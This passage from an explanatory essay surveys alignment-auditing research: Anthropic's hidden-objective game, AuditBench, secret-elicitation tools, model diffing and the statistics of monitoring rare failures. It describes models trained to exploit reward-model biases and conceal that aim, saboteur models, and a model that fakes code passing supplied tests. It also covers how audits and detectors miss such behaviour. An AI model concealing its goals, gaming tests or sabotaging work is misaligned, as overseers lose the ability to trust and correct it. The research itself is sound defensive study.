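| Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions unusually often | Yes, for anyone who compared enough answers | Jiang and colleagues, with a language model as judge |
| Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line | No | Anthropic, by intervening on features |

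In every row, the people who made the discovery also did the main check. Only the last discovery required access to the model's activations, and it concerns poetry. Peng and colleagues mention one discovery that is more clearly relevant to safety, which also came from text. SAEs applied to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots revealed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

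### Keeping score

Planting facts is the most direct test, because it is the only way to count what a method missed. The ten odd texts and the Wikipedia topics were both tests of this kind. But whoever plants the facts may choose ones that suit the method. For example, an SAE is likely to have latents for both Croatian and emojis.

Experiments can then test whether a lead holds in the world and not just in the dataset. Sengupta and colleagues worked with a consumer brand to test the hypothesis that sign-up forms do better when they are centred and have a soft shadow. They sent half the visitors to the old page and half to the new one. The new page got 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one. It clearly worked better, but the test changed position and shadow together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Researchers can test a claim about a model in a similar way, by writing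 new prompts, as with Tulu-3, or changing the activations, and then checking whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

False leads waste time, and how much depends on how long each lead takes to check. If an investigator reads for r hours, collects n leads, spends c hours checking each one, and a share p prove true, she spends (r + nc)/(np) hours per confirmed finding. Suppose she reads for four hours and collects 20 leads. If each check takes half an hour, she spends 56 minutes per finding with a method that is right 75 per cent of the time and 44 minutes with one that is right 95 per cent of the time, a small difference. If each check means retraining a model and takes 40 hours, the figures are about 54 and 42 hours.

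Movva and colleagues report the computing time and cost of their method, and Jiang and colleagues count the tokens theirs uses. But a person still has to go through the leads, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this work is unavoidable because there are so many possible pairs. A fair trial would give several groups of investigators the same model and the same number of hours. Some groups would have SAEs, and the others would have only a language model and the transcripts. The organisers would have to plant something in the model itself, as Marks and colleagues did with a hidden objective.

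## The hidden-objective auditing game

In early 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that three of the teams succeeded. The fastest used an SAE, but Anthropic then found that searching the training data for similar text worked equally well. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAEs are useful for what safety researchers want to do.

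### Training a model to please its grader

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second network, the reward model, to imitate people's judgements of responses, and train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can score well by exploiting them.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, which they call biases. According to one, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette.

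The team first generated many documents that treated the biases as real, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and trained Claude on them. This taught the model about the biases but didn't make it exploit them. A second phase of training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52 biases.

By default, the resulting model's answers readily revealed its objective of getting high scores, which would have made the audit easy. The team therefore also trained it never to give the reason for its odd behaviour. Part of this training taught it that reward models penalise such admissions, which made concealment another way to get high scores.

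The other five biases served as a check. Adding chocolate to recipes and urging people to vote, another behaviour on the list, have nothing in common except that the documents describe both as things reward models favour. If training had given the model only 47 separate habits, that would not explain why it also showed the remaining five, or why it exploited new biases that the team described to it during testing. A single rule, "do whatever reward models are believed to favour", predicts all of this, which is why the team calls it an objective.

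The check can fail, which makes passing it more informative. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. Training it next to imitate high-scoring responses led to weaker generalisation to the held-out biases than training it on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses.

It is less clear why the model follows the rule. The documents describe AI systems that exploit the biases, so the model may have learned to imitate those systems rather than to seek a high score for its own sake. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one reader described the model as following memorised instructions. The difference hardly affects the game, because either explanation leads an auditor to the same 52 behaviours, but it would matter for predicting how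 the model would act in situations the documents don't cover.

### Four teams with different access

The people who trained the model told the auditing teams nothing about how they had done it. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its data, and three of the four could examine a representative sample of the training data.

The teams first investigated however they liked. The organisers then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and any other bad behaviours with the same cause. To answer correctly, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and list the 52 biases.

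An auditor would soon notice that the model behaved strangely just by talking to it. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Auditors catalogued many such quirks. They also asked the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. A more aggressive tactic was to write the beginning of the model's answer for it, as private notes about what it should not mention. The model sometimes continued the notes by saying that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

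That last clue is much more useful than the chocolate, because an auditor with the training data can search it for "reward models". All three successful teams found the very small part of the data that discussed the biases. They could then get the full list by reading those documents or by asking the model for everything it knew about reward model biases. The model had been trained to hide its own motives, but it would still answer questions about the biases.

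The team without the training data was the one that failed.

### Ninety minutes with an SAE

A single researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and recorded which SAE latents were active. It then went through those latents one by one, reading the training data passages that activated each most strongly. For one latent, these passages discussed reward model biases.

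The team used the SAE as an index to the training data. The sentence led them to a latent, which led them to passages containing the answer. They didn't have to suspect reward models beforehand.

Anthropic says its researchers were astonished at first, because the model seemed to be thinking about its secret while refusing to state it, and the SAE seemed to have revealed what it was thinking. If that were the whole explanation, auditors could prompt any model to think about its motives and then search its active latents for anything sinister.

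### A search engine did as well

A simpler explanation is that the latent responds to the subject of AI systems with undesirable behaviour. The team's sentence and the documents are both about this subject, so the latent would be active on both whether or not the model was representing its own objective.

To test this, the researchers tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to that of a query. They searched the training data directly with the same sentence. This was equally effective at finding the documents on reward model biases, and it required neither an SAE nor the audited model.

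The researchers knew the answer when they ran this comparison, but that gave semantic search little unfair advantage. The query came from the SAE team and doesn't mention reward models, and an auditor who could think of it for use with the SAE could also have thought of it for semantic search.

The SAE team's win was genuine, since it found the documents without knowing what it was looking for. But the win can't support the claim that SAEs reveal information a model withholds, because a method without access to the model's internals got the same result. It also fails the test for a fair comparison that Marks later set out. SAEs may have had a small advantage, too. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Anthropic had trained its SAE on the synthetic documents, which would have made it more likely to have latents for the biases.

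Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, and writes that its work so far "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice".

### Where the search failed

The researchers also looked for a case where the two methods would give different results. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why it is there. If she uses the recipe as her search query, she finds more recipes. But if she looks at the latents active while the model writes the recipe, she finds many about cooking and some about reward model biases.

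She can also intervene on those latents. When the researchers switched them on and off, they found that the latents were responsible for the chocolate. A search can find a suspicious document, but it can't show that what the model learned from the document causes a particular behaviour. Of the project's results, this one comes closest to the safety side's claim for interpretability, because it connects a visible oddity to a cause the model was trained to conceal.

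The search probably should have used a better query, though. An auditor who had noticed the chocolate would be more likely to search for "AI adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong" than to paste in the whole recipe, and a document that describes exactly this bias should rank high. Her query would work only because she had already noticed what was odd. The latents could help even if she hadn't, but that is a small advantage when the oddity is this obvious.

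The researchers also knew which latents they hoped to find. A blind auditor looking at the same list would have had to decide that the latents about reward models mattered and the ones about eggs didn't. That may be easy, since reward models have nothing to do with omelettes, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Getting other characters to talk

After the game, the researchers compared eight auditing techniques on the same model, without blinding. Two rely on a language model's ability to write as different characters. Training had taught the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as other characters.

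In one technique, the model writes the user's side of the conversation as well as its own, and the simulated user sometimes asks a question that reveals the secret. In the other, the auditor supplies the start of a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour, stopping just before the cause, and the model continues it. Sheshadri and colleagues quote the original study's success rates as 1.2 per cent of samples for the first technique and 11.4 per cent for the second. Even these rates are useful, because each sample takes little compute. An auditor would need, on average, about nine continuations of the third-person account to get one that reveals something.

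| Technique | What it turned up | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Many quirks, with vague excuses | Chat |
| Self-rating | 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy | Chat |
| Writing the start of the answer | Sometimes, that the model avoids mentioning reward models | Control over the model's side of the chat |
| Simulated user | Information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples | Control over whose turn the model writes |
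| Third-person account | Information about the biases in 11.4 per cent of samples | Free-form text completion |
| Semantic search | The documents about the biases | Training data |
| SAE latents | The same documents, and latents that cause the chocolate | Activations, an SAE and training data |

The third-person account needs no training data, so an auditor without access to that data might still have solved the game. The losing team's failure therefore doesn't prove that the data was necessary. One LessWrong reader doubted whether that team was as good as professional jailbreakers.

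But these techniques may have succeeded largely because of how Anthropic planted the secret. In the same discussion, one of the researchers explained that the model was trained on many documents stating that language models exploit reward model biases, which gave it the true explanation in words. Even with an empty prompt, it produced text about the biases 2.4 per cent of the time. He called this purely an artefact of the training and expected the rate to be about zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training text.

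The replication also shows that a technique that works on one model can fail on another with the same secret. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their Llama model against an automated interrogator that kept generating new ways to get a confession. They then tried the simulated user and the third-person account 100 times each, and both essentially failed, even though neither had been part of that training.

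### What blindness adds

The auditors in the game started without a concept or a hypothesis, unlike the methods tested in AxBench and MIB. Like the investigator of the travel assistant, they had to choose what to investigate, recognise relevant clues, and decide when they had explained enough.

The replication shows that an audit's result can depend heavily on whether the auditors already know the hidden objective. Conversation with the model had failed, so Sheshadri and colleagues turned to a public SAE for Llama that had never been trained on the documents. They added up each latent's activity on the token that marks the assistant's turn and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One was active on the documents and also whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by giving a country's population in brackets, using needless decimals or recommending a film.

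This latent is an excellent find for someone who already knows the hidden objective, because it links behaviours that have nothing else in common, but an auditor who didn't know the objective would have had a harder time. In the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, with some machine learning, so a label based on that text would not have helped. The auditor would have had to notice that the brackets, the decimals and the films belonged together. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

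Blindness also lets auditors surprise the organisers. Anthropic says the game revealed promising techniques that it had not considered before.

The game did not include a harmless model, although a real auditor has to be able to conclude that a model is fine. The auditors knew that something was wrong with the model they were given, so none of them could lose by raising a false alarm.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) added this missing element. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated interrogator. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below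 50 per cent for each of the others.

The harmless models made the task harder because they behaved somewhat erratically, and one gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. Only one saboteur stood out in the interrogator's summary and average scores. Bowman found the evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the most worrying scores. Testing harmless models was necessary to learn that the averages couldn't distinguish them from two of the saboteurs.

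Two harmless models are still too few to estimate how often such an audit wrongly flags a harmless model. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs had also not been trained to avoid detection, and reading what they wrote was enough to catch them, so this game could not show whether interpretability catches saboteurs that reading would miss.

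### One model and four teams

Anthropic concluded from the original game that access to training data was crucial. The result fits that conclusion, but a result from four teams can't establish it alone. If exactly one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill or bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. How the other three teams won is better evidence, since all of them relied on finding the documents.

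The same problem affects the comparison that matters most for interpretability, because there were too few teams to tell how much the SAE contributed. The team that won in 90 minutes had an SAE, but it also had the data and at least one very capable researcher.

The planted flaw was also unusually well documented. Anthropic acknowledges that a real model's training data may contain no small set of documents that explains everything wrong with it. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that much of what worked in the game might fail if a model picked up a hidden aim during reinforcement learning. There might then be no incriminating text for semantic search to find. The passages that made the winning SAE latent so easy to interpret would also be missing, though an SAE might still have a latent that was active when the model acted on its aim. The game didn't include this case, which would be a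 fairer test of whether SAEs can do something that searching can't.

The organisers' definition of success also favoured searching for documents. A team that understood the objective perfectly but had found only 30 of the behaviours would have fallen short of a correct answer. Another team could win by reading the right file, without learning how the model represented its objective or what triggered it. Grading answers against the list of 52 was easy, but it tested knowledge of how the model had been made at least as much as knowledge of the model itself. Auditors of a released model have no such list, so they can't tell whether they have found every problem.

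More games would help with most of these limits, but human auditors can't play the same game twice because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors differ in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game from the same starting point, and found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning.

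## AuditBench, a benchmark for audits of hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the 2025 audit's four human teams and single model with an AI agent and 56 models. This allowed the researchers to repeat each audit many times and change only the tools. The agent did best with tools that don't use the audited model's activations.

### Fourteen behaviours, each trained in four ways

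All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

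The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. It trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained document models on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The document models' training data therefore describes the flaw, as it did for the model in the 2025 audit, while the transcript models' data only contains examples of it.

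Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and transcript models on about 9 per cent. The team therefore collected confessions with an automated interrogator and had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing. Half of the 56 models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half learned through a method called KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say and made the models harder to audit.

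### An investigator with ten guesses

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in each test it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The investigator audits every target model 16 times with each tool, so each tool's overall score comes from 896 audits.

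Three of the black-box tools had appeared in the 2025 audit: starting the target's answer for it (prefilling), having it write the user's messages (user sampling), and having it continue raw text (text completion). Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results. Another tool supplies summaries of 50 earlier conversations between the target and Petri, an open-source auditing agent.

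There are five white-box tools. One lists active SAE latents with their labels. Another, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer, which shows what words the model would produce if it stopped there. A third, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The last two steer the target, one towards honesty and the other towards its activations when a prefilled opening prompts it to confess.

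Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an auditor who made nine false accusations and one true one would still succeed. Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) let an auditor conclude that a model had no hidden quirk. The auditor read answers that the untrained Llama gave under a prompt forbidding the model to deny having a goal. It cleared Llama only 8 per cent of the time, and usually accused it of trying to maximise user engagement. Under two other prompts the auditor cleared Llama about half the time, which is still a high rate of false alarms.

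### The scores

The table gives the share of audits in which one of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

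Text completion, user sampling and prefilling did not help the agent until a second model wrote the prompts. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from these unusual formats and how much from sending so many varied prompts. To separate the two, Sheshadri and colleagues would have needed a configuration in which a second model sends 100 ordinary chat messages, but none of their 13 configurations did this.

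Success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits of document models trained by imitation and 82.6 per cent of those trained with KTO. Its overall average of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on transcript models. A model that has learned from documents about its flaw may well write another such document when given raw text to continue, which would explain the gap.

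On transcript models trained with KTO, the average over all tools was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document models trained by imitation. On these, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9 per cent with white-box tools, compared with 40.2 per cent with chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. Activation oracles and confession steering helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens added little. White-box tools made almost no difference on transcript models trained by imitation, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on models trained with KTO.

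The best case for SAEs comes from a document model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses particular laws. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, because latents about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The model was one of 12 that the team had used to tune its tools, so all these figures may be slightly too high.

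No white-box tool helped with the model that is positive only towards Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, which has the target write the user's messages, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document model and 14 of 16 audits of the transcript model, both trained by imitation. The target wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then posed as one of them and noticed the difference in the target's responses.

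White-box tools might have done better with a different interface. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools each return a fixed report on how the target processes 50 general questions. If the agent thinks of a revealing question, it can't see which latents are active while the target answers it. Researchers in the 2025 audit could inspect latents this way, which is how they connected chocolate in recipes to reward models. The scaffolded black-box tools, by contrast, let the agent give a hint about what to try next.

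### Evidence the agent could not use

Full audits are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool by itself. In one of these tests, a judge that knows the hidden behaviour reads the tool's outputs and decides whether each would point an auditor towards the behaviour. Some tools that gave useful evidence in these tests did not help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

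One example is a model that cheats at programming. When it gets a problem that can't be solved, it writes code that works only on the supplied tests and presents it as a complete solution. Suppose a user asks for a function that decides whether any given program will ever stop running, which is impossible, and supplies three test programs with the answers yes, no and yes. The model could write a function that recognises those three programs and returns the matching answers.

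For this model, the SAE tool listed a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". A judge who knows about the cheating can see that the label is relevant. To discover the cheating, the agent would have needed to suspect from the label that the model fakes solutions, give the model an impossible problem with tests, and read its code. Instead, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, which would rarely prompt the model to cheat.

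The problem with SAEs also occurred with Petri summaries. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

Sheshadri and colleagues give two more reasons for the gap. First, agents often underuse good tools. They never called text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available, and when they had prefilling, they often wrote openings that the target would probably have written anyway. Second, tools can distract agents. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. The agents with summaries caught the model that defers to users who are wrong more often (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17), but caught the one that withholds information to protect animals less often (37 compared with 60). Honesty steering distracted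 agents in a different way, by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

A simple calculation shows how a good tool can make an auditor worse. Let e be the chance that the tool produces useful evidence about a model, u the chance that the agent turns such evidence into the right guess, and c the chance that it otherwise finds the behaviour by chatting. The agent's success rate is then

eu + (1 − eu)c.

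Suppose e is 0.6 and u is 0.2, and that time spent on the tool's output lowers c from 0.36 to 0.25. The success rate is then 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34, slightly below the 0.36 from chat alone. A benchmark that tests the tool by itself measures something like e, so it would show the tool working for 60 per cent of models.

So a good score for latent labels in SAEBench, or for detection in AxBench, may be necessary for a useful auditing tool, but it doesn't show that an investigator would find more with the tool. AuditBench's scores have the opposite weakness, since u and c depend on the agent. A more capable agent might get much more out of the same SAE, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap. Developers of auditing tools therefore need both kinds of test. If the agent fails to use good evidence from a tool, they can present the evidence differently or use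 a better agent, but neither will help if the tool doesn't provide good evidence.

### Asking for a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave the auditor an easier job by telling it what kind of secret to look for. They trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a word it must never say. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies that it does.

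Prefilling, a black-box method, worked best overall. When the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Having the model complete the user's side of the conversation worked similarly well. The logit lens and SAEs generally improved on reading the conversation alone, but by less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no sign of it. Almost every method failed to reveal the secret word when they asked for it directly, though prefilling worked better when they asked in another language.

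Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried a different white-box method on these models. An activation oracle is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its input. The researcher writes a question that contains placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's computation, she adds an activation v from the suspect model to the placeholder's own activation h:

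h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), then h′ = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the tone that a system prompt set for the assistant, and others are about which words came just before or after the activations. None of the training activations come from models with planted secrets.

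The oracle beat the earlier white-box methods, scoring 59 per cent against 52 on the encoded instruction and 21 per cent against 4 on the secret word. It also matched or beat the best black-box method, a prefilled user turn, on two of the three secrets. It presumably fell short on the encoded instruction, where black-box methods had exceeded 90 per cent. In a separate test on models trained to give bad advice, the oracle tied with an existing white-box method, and both did slightly better than black-box questioning.

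Oracles often guess wrongly, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that current oracles can be vague and may make things up. It also notes that oracles are hard to test because they may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could just read the text. Karvonen and colleagues had checked for this with facts about invented people. The text contained only a person's name, so the oracle had to get the facts from what the suspect model had learned. On the open models, their oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained one, so it can recover something that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

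A newer method gets the suspect model to describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave each of hundreds of copies of Llama a known behaviour, then trained one LoRA adapter that makes any of them state its behaviour when asked. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this adapter, compared with 53 for the best black-box tool and 44 for the best white-box tool. But these figures date from before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a mistake in their KTO training data. On the corrected models, scaffolded text completion scores 58.0, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than it seemed.

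The adapter changes the model's weights, but using it doesn't require understanding any activations, so it isn't interpretability under Marks's strict definition. It also doesn't reliably reveal the causes of a model's behaviour. On the replica of the model from the 2025 audit, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the objective that explained them.

### Comparing two models

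Auditors can also use model diffing, which compares a model with an earlier version to find what changed. Jiang and colleagues had found larger differences between chatbots with an SAE than with a language model that read the chatbots' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues improved the language-model method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Their version records how two models' answers differ on each of 1,000 real user prompts, groups similar differences, and summarises each group as a hypothesis.

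A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the described behaviour appeared and, in those cases, how often the hypothesis identified the right model. One hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 17 of the prompts (3.4 per cent) but was right every time. The two methods performed about equally on both measures.

The language model's descriptions were usually more useful. When a new version of Google's Gemini began to use more tables, the language-model method reported the change as more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that one fine-tuned model's answers were about a seventh as long as before. The SAE method was more explicit about an increase in mathematical notation in Gemini. Overall, the two methods performed nearly equally well, which weakens the case Jiang and colleagues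 had made for SAEs.

As in Jiang and colleagues' study, the SAE belonged to a separate model that processed the answers, so neither method used the activations of the models being compared.

Both methods failed on one of Cywiński and colleagues' gender models, although prefilling had worked very well on this kind of model in an earlier test. In that test, the auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two answers to choose from. This time, the methods had to identify gender without that information, from answers in which the model never stated its assumption. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed that assumption.

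### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

White-box methods clearly beat black-box questioning in another test, but its researchers took the result as a warning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or others had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on random web text, subtracted the original's activations from the new model's, and averaged the differences over the first few tokens. These averages revealed the planted subject even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added the baking model's average difference to its activations and asked it for a joke, it wrote about baking.

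An agent that saw these results identified the general subject of the training for 30 of the 33 models (91 per cent). The best black-box agent did so for 39 per cent, although it could question the models ten times as often. Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time, and it keeps doing so when it reads about other subjects.

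Broader training, of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the planted facts less well. When white-box methods did unrealistically well on the secret word in an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues likewise fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

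These traces may help explain the pattern in AuditBench. Half of the data for implanting a behaviour in a transcript model is ordinary conversation, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such mixing for the documents. White-box tools helped on the document models but not on the transcript models, as we would expect if the tools were partly detecting overfitting. But the documents also describe the behaviour in words, which could produce the same pattern. These descriptions probably help black-box tools too, since text completion did so well on the same models. Planted flaws therefore don't always favour white-box methods.

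Training can also introduce behaviours by accident. After the first release of AuditBench, the team noticed that some KTO models kept writing after finishing their answer and made up the user's reply. On average, 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented replies on a targeted test fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent.

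A planted behaviour can also appear so seldom that an agent can hardly be blamed for missing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with AuditBench, using criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. Seven passed. The main AuditBench scores come from the Llama models, so this result doesn't directly undermine them.

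In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary models, with no planted behaviours, and find its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma misread a short function for choosing random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

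The team then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In the black-box baseline, Claude only read the conversation. Other versions could also consult SAE latents, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. None predicted better than the baseline. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

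All three kinds of tool had helped in audits of planted flaws. But predicting what an edit will do to a visible behaviour is a different task from discovering a hidden behaviour, so the change of task may explain the result as much as the absence of a planted flaw does. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the tools alter activations, because doing so could have revealed the answer, so they did not test whether steering would have helped.

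Shenoy and colleagues compared planted and pre-existing flaws more directly. The model reported a behaviour in 22 to 26 per cent of answers when they added it after training the adapter, but in 8 to 10 per cent when the model already had it before they trained the adapter. The second case is closer to a real audit, where a flaw may come from the same training as the model's other behaviours and there may be no copy without the flaw for comparison.

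### Harder to call the wrong task

AxBench supplies the concept and the probing studies supply labelled examples, which defenders of interpretability could object to. AuditBench supplies neither, so the agent has to work out what to look for in models trained to hide what they do. Marks himself co-wrote the benchmark. Supporters of SAEs would have welcomed a good result, so the poor one should also count as evidence, at least against the present tools.

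They can still point out that each agent had only one extra tool, whereas a real auditing team would use several. A white-box tool that does poorly on average would still be useful if it found behaviours that the other tools missed. The two cases that Sheshadri and colleagues highlight don't show this, because scaffolded black-box tools found both behaviours more often than any white-box tool did. To test the idea, researchers could give the agent scaffolded prompting in every audit and an activation oracle in only half of them.

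AuditBench also leaves out the safety side's hardest case, the one in Marks's strongest argument, where two models answer identically on every input testers can produce. All of AuditBench's behaviours appear in a model's answers to the right prompt, so an auditor who tries enough prompts could in principle find them. The gender model comes closer to Marks's case, since it didn't reveal its hidden information on a thousand ordinary prompts, but a sentence in the right place still made it do so.

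## Assurance about the worst case

Nobody knows how many prompts an auditor would need to find every dangerous behaviour in a real model. Amodei writes that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes there could be very harmful. An average score reveals little about such mistakes, because a model that answers well 99.99 per cent of the time may fail at random in one conversation in 10,000, or every time one particular customer writes to it.

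### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. In general, n clean tests give a bound of about 3/n. A service with a million conversations a day could pass all 10,000 tests and still have up to 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean tests.

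The bound also covers only inputs like those in the tests. People who write jailbreaks look for inputs that testers didn't try, and a model that misbehaves only on a signal no tester can produce will pass any number of tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, argue that very small probabilities matter partly because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common.

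If an auditing tool found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours, and those were a random sample of the behaviours that matter, it could still miss up to about 19 per cent of the rest, at 95 per cent confidence. A tool with that miss rate would find all 14 about 5 per cent of the time (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

### Ninety-five catches and 9,999 false alarms

A company could instead monitor its model in use and step in when something looks wrong. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95 per cent of bad episodes but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million episodes, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

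This detector is still useful. Reviewers have to read about 10,000 episodes instead of a million, and an episode that passes has only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being bad. But at five minutes each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours, and five bad episodes would still get through. Catching the other 95 would not make up for a catastrophe in one of those five.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would take more than 30,000 harmless episodes with no false alarms.

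### Proving that a model finds the largest number

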